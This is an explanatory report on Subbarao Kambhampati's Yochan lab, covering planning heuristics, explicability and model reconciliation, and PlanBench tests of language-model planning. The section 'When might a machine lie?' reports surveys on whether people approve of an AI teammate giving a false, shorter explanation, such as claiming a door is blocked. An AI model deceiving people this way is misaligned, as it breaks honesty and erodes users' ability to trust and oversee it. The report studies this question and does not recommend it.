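# Subbarao Kambhampati's Yochan lab, its researchers and their influence

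## What is the Yochan lab, and what did its early students work on?

Yochan is the artificial intelligence research group that Subbarao Kambhampati directs at Arizona State University (ASU). He joined the university in August 1991, according to his curriculum vitae (Kambhampati, 2024), and the group grew up around him. He had previously held a two-year research post at Stanford and, before that, written a doctoral thesis on reusing and modifying plans at Maryland in 1989 (University of Maryland, *Subbarao Kambhampati*). Yochan Research Group (2007) explained on its blog that its name comes from *yochana*, a Sanskrit word for a plot or a plan, and that the name apparently also had a Japanese meaning, which the members had yet to find out.

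The lab's work falls into three periods. Until about 2010 it mainly studied automated planning, which means computing a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Minh Do is probably the best-known student of those years. The group then turned to human-aware AI, its name for systems that take into account what people know, want and expect of them. Tathagata Chakraborti led much of that work, including early papers on explicability (how closely a machine's behaviour matches what an observer expects) and model reconciliation (explaining a plan by correcting the observer's beliefs). Since 2022 the group has concentrated on whether language models can plan. Karthik Valmeekam, first author of the PlanBench benchmark, is its best-known researcher on that question.

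Several of Kambhampati's early students worked on databases rather than planning. He gave a talk titled "Human-Aware AI" as early as 2007. On his home page, *Subbarao Kambhampati*, he writes that he lately "discovered humans, and decided they are fun to keep around".

### How automated planning works

Blocksworld is the usual small example. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

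A *state* is the list of facts that hold at one moment, such as "C is on A" and "nothing is on C". An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Moving C to the table requires that nothing is on C. It makes "C is on the table" and "nothing is on A" true, and "C is on A" false. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that can run in order from the starting state and that ends with the *goal* true. The shortest plan here has three steps: move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

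A *domain model* is a formal description of the available actions, including what each requires, changes and costs. The standard notation for domain models and planning problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *classical planner* takes the domain model, the starting state and the goal, and searches for a plan. A *verifier* only checks a plan it is given. If someone proposes moving A onto B first, the verifier checks the plan against the domain model and reports that this step fails because C is still on A. Checking a plan takes one pass through it, while finding one can take far longer.

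Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, note that planning is PSPACE-complete even in its simplest form, which in practice means that no known algorithm is fast on every problem. They also observe that almost none of the standard test problems is nearly that hard. In nearly all of them, a program could in principle find some plan, if not the shortest, in a reasonable time, but it is difficult to know where to search.

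So planners use a *heuristic*, an estimate, quick to compute, of how many actions separate a state from the goal. Naive estimates soon go wrong. For instance, counting unmet goals would favour putting A on B as soon as C is out of the way, since that meets one of the two goals. But A then has to come off before B can go onto C. Most of the early Yochan work was about estimating distance while accounting for these interactions between goals.

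Better estimates made planners much faster. Kambhampati and Bryce recall in *Tutorial on Planning Graph Based Reachability Heuristics* (2006) that planners once took minutes to produce plans of six to ten actions. By 2006, planners could produce plans of a hundred actions in seconds.

### The planning graph as a source of estimates

Two lines of work from outside ASU came first. Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst's Graphplan, from 1995, introduced the *planning graph*, a layered record of which facts and actions might become possible and how soon. Layer 0 holds the facts of the starting state. The program adds every action whose preconditions appear in that layer, then every fact those actions could produce, and repeats. Once a fact or action appears, it stays in all later layers. The program also marks pairs of actions or facts that cannot occur together, known as *mutexes*. Building the graph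 is quick, but Graphplan then searched it for a plan, which can take exponential time.

HSP, a planner by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, instead searched through states. It estimated the remaining distance by assuming that actions never make anything false and adding up the difficulty of each goal as if the goals were independent.

Yochan joined the two by having the program build the planning graph, skip Graphplan's slow search of it, and use it only to measure distance. In *Extracting Effective and Admissible State Space Heuristics from the Planning Graph* (2000), XuanLong Nguyen, then a master's student, and Kambhampati argued that planners such as HSP-r, the version of HSP that searches backwards from the goal, did badly in several domains because they ignored interactions between goals, and that the mutexes in a planning graph capture those interactions. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Sanchez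 Nigenda (2002) gave the full account in a journal article, *Planning graph as the basis for deriving heuristics for plan synthesis*.

In a small example, there are four actions and no facts are true at the start. Action a makes p true. Action b needs p and achieves the goal g1. Action c needs p and makes q true. Action d needs q and achieves the goal g2.

| Layer | New actions | New facts |
|---|---|---|
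| 1 | a | p |
| 2 | b, c | g1, q |
| 3 | d | g2 |

The *level* of a fact is the layer where it first appears, so g1 has level 2 and g2 has level 3. The true answer is 4, because a, b, c and d must each run once. The "max" estimate is the larger level, 3, which is too low because it leaves out b, an action not on the path to g2. The "sum" estimate adds the levels to get 5, which is too high because it counts a twice.

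A *relaxed plan* gives the correct count of four actions. Working backwards, g2 needs action d, d needs q and so action c, and c needs p and so action a. Then g1 needs action b, which also needs p, but a already provides it. The count is exact here because no action in the example makes anything false. In general, a relaxed plan ignores such deletions, so its count is only an estimate.

Max never overestimates, so a search that uses it can guarantee a shortest plan, but it can also be nearly useless. Kambhampati and Bryce give a case where one action achieves the goal but needs a hundred facts, each from a different action. The goal appears at level 2 but takes 101 actions to reach.

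Deletions cause a different kind of error. *AltAlt* (Sanchez Nigenda, Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2000), the paper on the planner that the group built around these heuristics, describes a robot that must carry a key to the far corner of a three-by-three grid and come back. A planner working backwards from the goal soon generates a state in which the robot holds the key and stands in both corners at once. The sum estimate is 6 for this impossible state and 7 for each of the two sensible alternatives, so the search pursues the impossible one. HSP-r could not solve the problem.

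Their remedy adds a penalty to the relaxed plan. For two facts p and q, write lev(p) for the level of p and lev({p, q}) for the first layer where both appear without a mutex between them. The degree of conflict is

δ(p, q) = lev({p, q}) − max(lev(p), lev(q)).

If the facts do not interfere, δ is zero. If they can never hold together, δ is infinite once the graph is fully grown, and the planner discards the state. The full estimate is the length of the relaxed plan plus the largest δ among pairs of facts that the state requires.

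The adjustment could slow planning down. On a Towers of Hanoi problem with a 511-step solution, the tutorial's figures show that the sum estimate took 16 seconds and the adjusted one took 48. But the adjusted estimate took 96 seconds to solve a hard grid problem on which both simpler estimates failed. Sanchez Nigenda and colleagues also found that they could stop building the graph early. In a scheduling domain, AltAlt could not get past problem 81 with the full graph, but it reached problem 111 with the partial graph, with no appreciable loss in plan quality.

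The 2002 article places AltAlt in the top tier of planners on the problems from the 2000 planning competition, based on a comparison the group ran itself after the event. FF, by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, excelled at the competition and also takes its estimate from a relaxed plan in a planning graph. Hoffmann and Nebel illustrate the method with much the same example, in which two goals share a precondition, HSP's sum gives four, and the relaxed plan gives the correct three. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, since the AltAlt paper of September 2000 already cites a technical report by Hoffmann. Unlike FF's basic estimate, AltAlt's includes a penalty for conflicts.

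The group also used planning graphs to revive partial-order planning, an older approach that leaves actions unordered until a conflict requires ordering them. On one robot-transport problem in the tutorial, the established partial-order planner UCPOP found no solution and Graphplan took 47 minutes. RePOP, which adds planning-graph heuristics to UCPOP, took under three seconds.

### What the early students added

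The students of the 1990s mostly worked on making existing planners learn or specialise. Laurie Ihrig's 1996 doctorate was on solving new problems by replaying the decisions behind old plans, and Biplav Srivastava's, in 2000, was on reasoning about resources separately from cause and effect. The next group of students shared a common tool, the planning graph.

Minh Do first used the planning graph for search rather than for estimates. Solving a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) means assigning a value to each variable while following rules about which values can go together. In *Planning Graph as a (Dynamic) CSP* (2000), Kambhampati had treated Graphplan's search as a CSP and borrowed techniques that made it up to a thousand times faster. Do and Kambhampati went further in *Solving planning-graph by compiling it into CSP*, automatically translating the whole graph into a CSP that a standard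 solver could solve. Each fact in each layer becomes a variable, its possible values are the actions that could produce it, and the mutexes become the rules. An earlier system by Peter van Beek and Xinguang Chen had also treated planning as a CSP, but people had to write the encoding by hand for every domain.

The basic version, GP-CSP, had uneven results. It solved one logistics problem in 16 seconds using 5 megabytes of memory, while Graphplan took half an hour and 177 megabytes. On a blocks problem, GP-CSP took 138 seconds and Graphplan took 1.4 seconds. Blackbox, a rival planner that translates planning problems into true-or-false logic, solved a logistics problem in about two minutes that GP-CSP had not solved after three hours. Even so, in 2010 the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) gave Do and Kambhampati's 2000 paper on planning as constraint satisfaction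 an honourable mention in its award for influential papers from ten years earlier.

Do's doctoral project was Sapa, a planner for problems in which actions take time, consume resources such as fuel, and have to meet deadlines. In these problems, the number of steps in a plan is a poor measure of its quality. Taking a taxi and taking a bus are each one action, but the taxi is quicker and the bus is cheaper. In *Sapa*, Do and Kambhampati (2003) therefore used the planning graph to estimate both cost and *makespan*, the time from the start of a plan to its end. A final pass loosens the finished plan's timing to give whoever carries it out more room to adjust. Do and Kambhampati report that Sapa was among the best general-purpose planners for time and resource problems at the 2002 competition.

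Daniel Bryce worked on planning when the state itself is uncertain. If a robot does not know which of several doors is locked, the planner has to reason about a *belief state*, the set of all states that might be the real one. Twenty independent yes-or-no unknowns give over a million possible states. A distance estimate has to combine the distances from many states, with the same trade-offs as in the small example: using the largest distance leaves out work that only the other states need, while adding the distances counts shared actions repeatedly. *Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search* (Bryce, Kambhampati and Smith, 2006) extended the planning-graph estimates to this setting, and a 2008 paper by the three extended them to planning with probabilities.

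J. Benton worked on partial satisfaction planning, for cases where a machine has more goals than it has the resources to achieve. The planner assigns values to goals and costs to actions, then looks for the plan with the greatest *net benefit*, value minus cost. Kambhampati and Bryce illustrate this with a Mars rover. Reporting on soil and rock samples together is worth 110 and costs 65, for a net benefit of 45. Adding a photograph worth 20 raises the cost to 100, so the net benefit drops to 30 and the rover should leave the photograph out. Trying every subset of goals is impractical when there are many, so the group's planners used relaxed plans to choose among them. One such planner, Yochan-ps, won a distinguished performance award at the 2006 planning competition. Menkes van den Briel brought in integer programming, the branch of operations research that optimises whole-number choices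 under constraints, and combined it with the planning graph in a system called Optiplan.

### What later planners took from this work

By 2007 planning graphs were, in the words of Bryce and Kambhampati (2007), in *A Tutorial on Planning Graph Based Reachability Heuristics*, "ubiquitous in state-of-the-art heuristic search planners". They had a stake in the matter, but other people's planners bear them out. LAMA, which won the main track for non-optimal classical planning at the 2008 competition, combines a variant of FF's relaxed-plan heuristic with *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. (In the three-block problem, a clear top on A is one.)

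That reflects the influence of the family of heuristics as a whole, and only slightly that of Yochan. Richter and Westphal (2010), in *The LAMA Planner*, trace LAMA's descent through HSP, FF and Fast Downward, the planner whose code they extended. Sapa and the Bryce–Kambhampati tutorial appear in their bibliography but not in that lineage. AltAlt's backward search with a conflict penalty did not become the standard design; FF's forward search with a plain relaxed plan came much closer.

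The systematic study of how to derive estimates from a planning graph traces to Yochan. This work covered how to get several estimates from one graph, which of them can overestimate, how mutexes correct them, and how to extend them to time, cost, uncertainty and competing goals. Part of this work is now textbook material. AI course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County cover the max and sum estimates alongside "set-level", the first layer where all the goals appear without a mutex. AltAlt uses the same quantity for pairs of facts.

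The extension to costs has been less successful. Richter and Westphal built action costs into LAMA's version of the FF heuristic and found that it did significantly worse than the version that ignored costs. The other cost-sensitive planners at the 2008 competition also did worse than plain FF, which ignored costs.

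## What are explicability and model reconciliation, and who uses them?

A planner computes the best plan for the domain model it has. A person watching a robot carry out that plan judges it by a *mental model*, their beliefs about the robot's goals, abilities and surroundings. When the two models differ, a sensible plan can look foolish. If a corridor has collapsed and only the robot's map shows it, the robot will take a longer route, and a supervisor with the old map will wonder why.

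Most of the group's human-aware work is about the gap between a robot's best plan and what a person expects it to do. The robot can do what the person expects, even if that plan is somewhat worse, or it can follow its own best plan and correct the person's beliefs. The monograph *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) covers both options.

### Doing what people expect

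The group has measured explicability, or how closely an agent's behaviour matches what people expect, in two ways. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Yu Zhang and colleagues ask people to label each of a robot's actions with the task it seems to serve, then use the labels to score the plan from 0 to 1. An action that seems to serve no task lowers the score.

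Anagha Kulkarni and colleagues instead compare the robot's plan with the plan a person would have expected. In *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), the robot picks the plan π that minimises

c(π) + δ(π, expected plan),

where c is the plan's cost and δ is a distance that takes in differences in the actions and in the states they pass through. The system learns from people how to weigh those differences.

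Sometimes the expected plan is very expensive or cannot work at all. Then the robot has to explain itself.

### Correcting the observer's model

Earlier programs explained a plan by justifying it in the planner's own model. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this a "soliloquy" that helps only a listener who already shares that model. They propose explaining a plan by changing the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it.

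Write M_R for the robot's model and M_H for the observer's mental model. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan π is optimal in M_R. An explanation E is a set of corrections, each of which brings one detail of M_H into line with M_R. The detail can be a fact about the starting state, a goal, or an action's precondition, effect or cost. Model reconciliation looks for

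the smallest E such that C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E).

In other words, once the observer accepts the corrections, no other plan looks better than the robot's. The result is a *minimally complete explanation*.

The paper's example is the Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and crouching. Its "tuck" action does both. A user who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, move, and put the block down, so the extra tuck looks pointless. Telling the user one fact, that the robot must tuck its arm before moving, is enough to explain the extra step.

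That explanation can fail if the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, but still does not know that tucking makes the robot crouch. The user would then expect a separate crouch, and the robot's plan would look wrong again. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest one that no later true correction can overturn. For the Fetch, it has two corrections, that tucking makes the robot crouch and that moving requires crouching, and it leaves out the requirement that the arm be tucked.

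To find a minimally complete explanation, the program searches through models instead of plans. It starts from M_H, makes one correction at a time, and computes an optimal plan in the corrected model after each one. It tries smaller sets of corrections first and stops when the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. For a monotonic explanation, it starts from M_R and works in the opposite direction to find the largest set of differences that it can safely leave unmentioned, and the explanation consists of the remaining differences.

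Chakraborti and colleagues tested this by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from standard domain models to simulate a mistaken observer. In Blocksworld, with ten differences between the models, complete explanations needed only two or three corrections and monotonic ones three to five. In a logistics domain with five differences, the explanations needed four or all five corrections, so they were little or no shorter than a full list of the differences.

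The search is slow because every step requires solving a planning problem, and ten differences give 1,024 possible models. On one Blocksworld problem, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to nearly two hours with ten. A faster version in the same paper replaces the full optimality test with quicker checks, such as whether every action in the plan contributes something. This cut the time on the logistics problems, but on two of them it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

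### When to explain and when to conform

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, and an observer sees only which one it takes. Route A costs 3 when clear, but rubble blocks it, and clearing the rubble raises the cost to 9. Route B costs 5. The observer thinks A is clear and so expects the robot to take it. The robot can take B and explain that A is blocked, or it can conform to the observer's expectation by taking A, which needs no explanation but costs 4 more than B.

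Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the planner minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)),

which is the number of corrections plus the extra cost of the plan, weighted by a constant α that the designer sets. Route B with its one correction scores 1 + α × 0 = 1. Route A scores 0 + α × 4. If α is 0.1, A scores 0.4 and the robot does what the observer expects. If α is 0.5, A scores 2 and the robot takes B and explains. The two are equal at α = 0.25, where one correction is worth exactly the 4 units of extra cost.

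In the group's demonstration with a robot in a damaged building, the path the supervisor expected no longer existed, so even the route closest to it required one correction to the supervisor's model. The robot's own best route required three corrections.

The formula includes only the robot's costs. A long or confusing explanation also takes effort to understand, but Chakraborti and colleagues leave the listener's effort for later work.

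*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) translates the whole problem into one that a classical planner can solve, which avoids the slow search through models. It also accounts for what an observer learns by watching the robot act. *Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024) is a journal-length treatment of the balance between explaining and conforming to expectations.

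### Do the explanations work on people?

In a second paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) report two studies they ran with human subjects. Both used a mock rescue in which a robot is inside a damaged building and its commander is outside with an outdated map.

In the first study, students played the robot, and each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve students only had to show that their plan worked and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people do produce minimally complete explanations, at least when they have a reason to be brief. The students were surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient,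 and many added written comments.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best one or just one that worked. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations chose correctly in the great majority of cases, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

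People asked for explanations much less often when the robot did what they expected. But conforming was expensive:

| Robot's behaviour | Average corrections | Average plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The expected plan | none | 16 |

This is reasonable evidence that people can use corrections to judge a plan, but weaker evidence that corrections are the best way to explain one, because every explanation in the game was a list of map corrections. The groups were also small and young, and a blocked corridor on a map is about the easiest kind of correction to understand. The paper's counts seem inconsistent, since 27 people with 12 maps each makes 324 cases, but it reports 382 that required explanations.

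Even the shortest possible explanation may not be the best one for the listener. The group's survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), notes that several explanations can tie for shortest and that users value some of them more than others.

### Three assumptions

The basic method relies on three assumptions that are doubtful outside a laboratory. The robot must know the observer's mental model, the observer must be able to work out the best plan in that model, and both must describe the world in the same terms.

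Knowing the person's mental model is probably the hardest part. The 2017 paper on model reconciliation notes that a robot would have to learn this model, but assumes for simplicity that it is available in PDDL. In *PLEASE*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023) object that in practice the machine is likely to be quite uncertain about what the person believes.

One of the group's replies is to learn people's reactions without writing out their beliefs, as Zhang and colleagues did with task labels. Another is to find an explanation that works for every mental model the person might plausibly have. This is safer, but the explanation is at least as long as the one for any single model, and the person may already know much of it.

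The second assumption does not fit the group's own data well. In the 2018 game, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this partly to scoring that rewarded caution and partly to people being imperfect planners.

Their main answer is to start explanations from a simplified version of the domain model, an approach Sreedharan, Siddharth Srivastava and Kambhampati proposed in 2018. When the user asks why the robot does not follow a particular alternative plan, the program puts back only the details needed to show that the alternative fails or is worse than the robot's plan. The user then has to follow only one comparison instead of considering all possible plans.

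A system that learns from raw images may have no internal symbol for words such as "key" or "ladder". One chapter of the monograph covers this problem, using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. The user supplies concepts, and the program uses samples of the agent's behaviour to build a small, approximate model in those terms. It can then explain, for example, that an action failed because a skull was in the way. The explanation is only as accurate as the model, so the program also computes a confidence level for it.

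*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a different approach, in which a user who asks "why not route A?" adds that route to the problem as a constraint. The planner then plans again, and the user compares the two plans. In the invented example, the plan using route A would have a cost of 9, against 5 for the original. The planner does not need to know what the user believes, but the user has to work out why route A's cost is higher.

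### When might a machine lie?

In the original method, every correction has to be true in the robot's model. Without that rule, the same search could find a shorter explanation that is false. The 2017 paper points out this possibility in its conclusion, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati then asked people what they thought of the possibility.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a study of 147 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 49 imagined a human teammate, 48 imagined a robot teammate, and 50 judged a robot that was speaking to a human. In one scenario, a rescuer takes a roundabout path because of several piles of rubble, and a teammate asks why. An honest answer has to mention every pile. A false answer, that one particular door is blocked, would be quicker and would satisfy the teammate.

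Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) report in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* that most people were clearly for or clearly against the deception across the scenarios. They were most tolerant when the robot was misled, and about 60% then approved of the lie about the door. When a human was misled, it made little difference whether a human or a robot did it. Approval generally fell if the teammate was going to find out.

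These answers came from people who were paid a dollar to respond to a hypothetical question and were not carrying out a real rescue, so they provide little evidence of how someone would react to being deceived by a real machine. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the problem to doctors withholding bad news from patients, a practice they note has lost considerable support. The monograph's preface says that designers should aim for systems that understand people's mental models without exploiting them to cause harm.

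### Learning what people want

Lin Guan and Mudit Verma, also in the group, worked on the related problem of how a machine can learn what people want from their feedback. The usual method shows someone two clips of behaviour and asks which is better, so the machine learns very little from each answer. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022), by Guan, Karthik Valmeekam and Kambhampati, lets the person say how the behaviour should change, for instance by making a robot's movements softer or faster. The system first learns each attribute from clips ranked by how strongly they show it, but someone has to supply those ranked clips. Across four tasks and nine attributes, it then took about ten rounds of feedback to get the desired behaviour, less than a tenth of what the usual method needed. In an earlier paper, *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Guan, Verma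 and colleagues had people mark the parts of an image that mattered to their judgement, and the program altered the other parts to create more training examples. Verma later worked with Katherine Metcalf on estimating which moments in a clip had decided a person's preference.

Sarath Sreedharan's group at Colorado State University has applied mental models to the same question. The group assumes that people instruct a machine based on what they believe about it, so they give it the wrong instructions when those beliefs are mistaken.

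*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a user who asks a household robot for tea. The nearest tea leaves are poor, and the user has not thought to ask for better ones, but does offer a plan to fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, but it can work out what the plan would achieve in the user's mental model. That outcome includes good tea and a used ladder, and the true goal must be among those facts. The robot can ask which of them matter and then find its own way to achieve them.

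In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan extend this to reward functions, which give a machine a numerical score to maximise. They call a reward misspecified if the user believes it will produce the desired outcome but at least one of the machine's optimal policies does not. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the user believes the reverse. Any reward that looks right to the user therefore makes the machine press the unsafe switch.

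They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward to discover, which is a problem for methods that try to infer one. The expectation itself, here "reach the safe state", carries over from one model to the other. The proof shows that such cases can arise from something as simple as a mislabelled switch, but not how common they are.

Turgay Caglar's 2025 dissertation came from the same group. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2024), Caglar, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and others tried using language models to choose among corrections to a planning model. Ordinary search can find many sets of corrections that make a problem solvable, and a language model can help pick the more plausible ones.

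### Use by other researchers

Model reconciliation has also spread to researchers with no apparent connection to Yochan. Besch, Mai and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a version for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm (*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, 2026). They take the name and basic idea from the 2017 paper but reject its assumption that the user's mental model is known. They consider this unrealistic because users won't write out everything they believe.

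The user asks a question such as "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?", and a language model compares it with the robot's records. The cup may be missing from the list of known objects, the robot may not have detected it, or a precondition may not hold. The user can also correct the robot, for example by pointing out that the microwave is actually open.

On 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system was always right about objects that the robot had failed to locate and right about unmet preconditions 79% of the time. Several errors came from a kitchen cabinet that the robot's database listed under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. Adding a short glossary, an unusually easy fix for this instance of the vocabulary problem, raised accuracy on unmet preconditions to 92%. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users find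 the explanations helpful.

Other researchers have changed the mathematics of model reconciliation. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020), by Stylianos Vasileiou, Alessandro Previti and William Yeoh, represents both models as sets of logical statements, so the method also applies to problems outside planning. Vasileiou has since written with Sreedharan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls model reconciliation a recurring theme in its field, and a robotics review, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), also presents explanation in terms of model reconciliation.

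The subject has its own workshop at ICAPS, the main planning conference. The workshop was formerly called Explainable AI Planning and is now called Human-Aware and Explainable Planning (HAXP). The programme for the June 2026 meeting in Dublin, ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026), lists nine papers. Sreedharan is an author of three, including "How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?", and Kambhampati sits on the steering committee, so the workshop is partly the group's own work. Yochan did not coin the term "human-aware planning", which Rachid Alami, an author of another of the nine papers, was using for robots in 2006.

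## What did the group find about language models and planning, and has it held up?

In its human-aware work, the group assumed a machine that could already plan. In 2022 it began testing whether language models could. Other researchers had reported that they could, but mostly on everyday tasks, where a model may recall a suitable sequence of steps from its training text. The group concluded that language models can't plan. That was a fair description of the models available until mid-2024, but it is wrong about the best models since 2025. The group's points about guarantees, computing cost and optimal plans have held up better.

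### How PlanBench works

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that generates questions and marks the answers automatically. One program creates random planning problems in PDDL and turns them into English with fixed templates. The prompt describes the available actions and their rules, shows a solved problem, and asks for a plan for a new one. Another program converts the answer back into PDDL. A verifier then runs the plan step by step and accepts it if it reaches the goal, even with unnecessary steps.

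In one of the eight kinds of test, the model has to write a plan. In others, it has to find an optimal plan, check a plan, predict the state after a series of actions, or replan after something unexpected happens. The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks.

The benchmark also includes obfuscated problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means picking up a block, "succumb" means putting one down, and a block "craves" the block it sits on. Other versions replace the names with random strings. A classical planner does equally well on all of them because it never uses the meanings of names. If a language model's score collapses on the obfuscated versions, its score on the original problems probably depended largely on familiar wording.

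GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain Blocksworld problems, against 7% for an earlier model, InstructGPT-3. In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati) reported that the best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had reached 63%. No conventional model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

A low Mystery score doesn't by itself show that a model was only recalling plans, since people would also find craving and succumbing harder to think about than blocks. But when Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key that translated the strange words back into ordinary ones, it still solved only 10% of the problems. GPT-4 could translate the words and solve a third of the plain problems, but it mostly failed when it had to do both.

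The same paper tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, within about a week of its release. The model solved 98% of the plain problems, 53% of the Mystery ones, and 37% when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found a similar drop in a package-delivery domain, from 94% on plain problems to 52% on obfuscated ones.

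o1-preview did worse on larger problems, solving 24% of 110 plain Blocksworld problems with six to twenty blocks. When the goal was impossible, it correctly identified this in 27 cases out of 100 and wrote a full plan in 54. It cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

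### Step-by-step prompts and self-checking

People who doubted the low scores often suggested better prompting, usually chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model worked examples with the reasoning written out. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested it on Blocksworld with prompts that ranged from general advice to an exact procedure for one narrow kind of problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.

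The prompts helped little unless they closely matched the problem, and the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. This failure is telling because a taller stack only requires repeating the same procedure more times. Stechly and colleagues saw similar failures on simpler tasks from earlier chain-of-thought studies, such as tracking coin flips.

Another suggestion was to let the model check its own work, since checking is usually easier than solving. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), the same three researchers tested GPT-4 on graph colouring (giving connected points different colours), an arithmetic puzzle and Blocksworld. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. It scored lower on colouring when it criticised its own answers, because it sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

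### How LLM-Modulo works

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks", proposed using a language model for guesses and leaving the checking to other programs. In the three-block problem from the start of this report, C sits on A and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A run might go like this:

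1. The language model proposes moving A onto B, then B onto C.
2. The verifier rejects the first action because C is on top of A, and the program adds this criticism to the prompt.
3. The model proposes moving C to the table, A onto B, and B onto C.
4. The verifier rejects the third action because A is now on top of B, and the program adds that criticism too.
5. The model proposes moving C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The verifier finds no fault, and the program returns the plan.

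Several critics can check a plan at once, for instance one for correctness and another for a user's preferences. The language model can also translate plans into the format each critic needs.

The verifier guarantees that any plan the system returns will work in the domain model, but the system may not return one, because the language model may never propose a correct plan. The verifier also can't check whether the domain model matches the world. If the domain model leaves out a truck's fuel, the verifier will approve a plan even if it would strand the truck. A valid plan may also be inefficient, since showing that no more efficient one exists is a planning problem in its own right.

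In the group's tests, the loop reached 82% on a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% in the delivery domain. Travel planning was harder. Atharva Gundawar and colleagues reported in 2024 that the loop multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on a benchmark of multi-day trips by 4.6, but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from zero to 5%, which suggests that the loop helps less when the model can't act on the criticism.

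Someone still has to write the domain model that a planning system uses. In 2023 Lin Guan, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and Kambhampati had GPT-4 draft domain models in PDDL. GPT-4 described more than 40 actions across three domains, and after corrections a planning system used these descriptions to solve 48 tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that this approach needs a person only while the domain model is being built and corrected.

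### What newer models can do

The strongest evidence against the group's conclusion comes from planning researchers who used much the same methods. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated) uses 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The models received PDDL files and had no tools, and a verifier checked every plan. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem.

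| System | Problems solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu, which had won its track at the 2023 competition, was the best of the three classical planners they tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu overall, but not in every domain. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, compared with 31.

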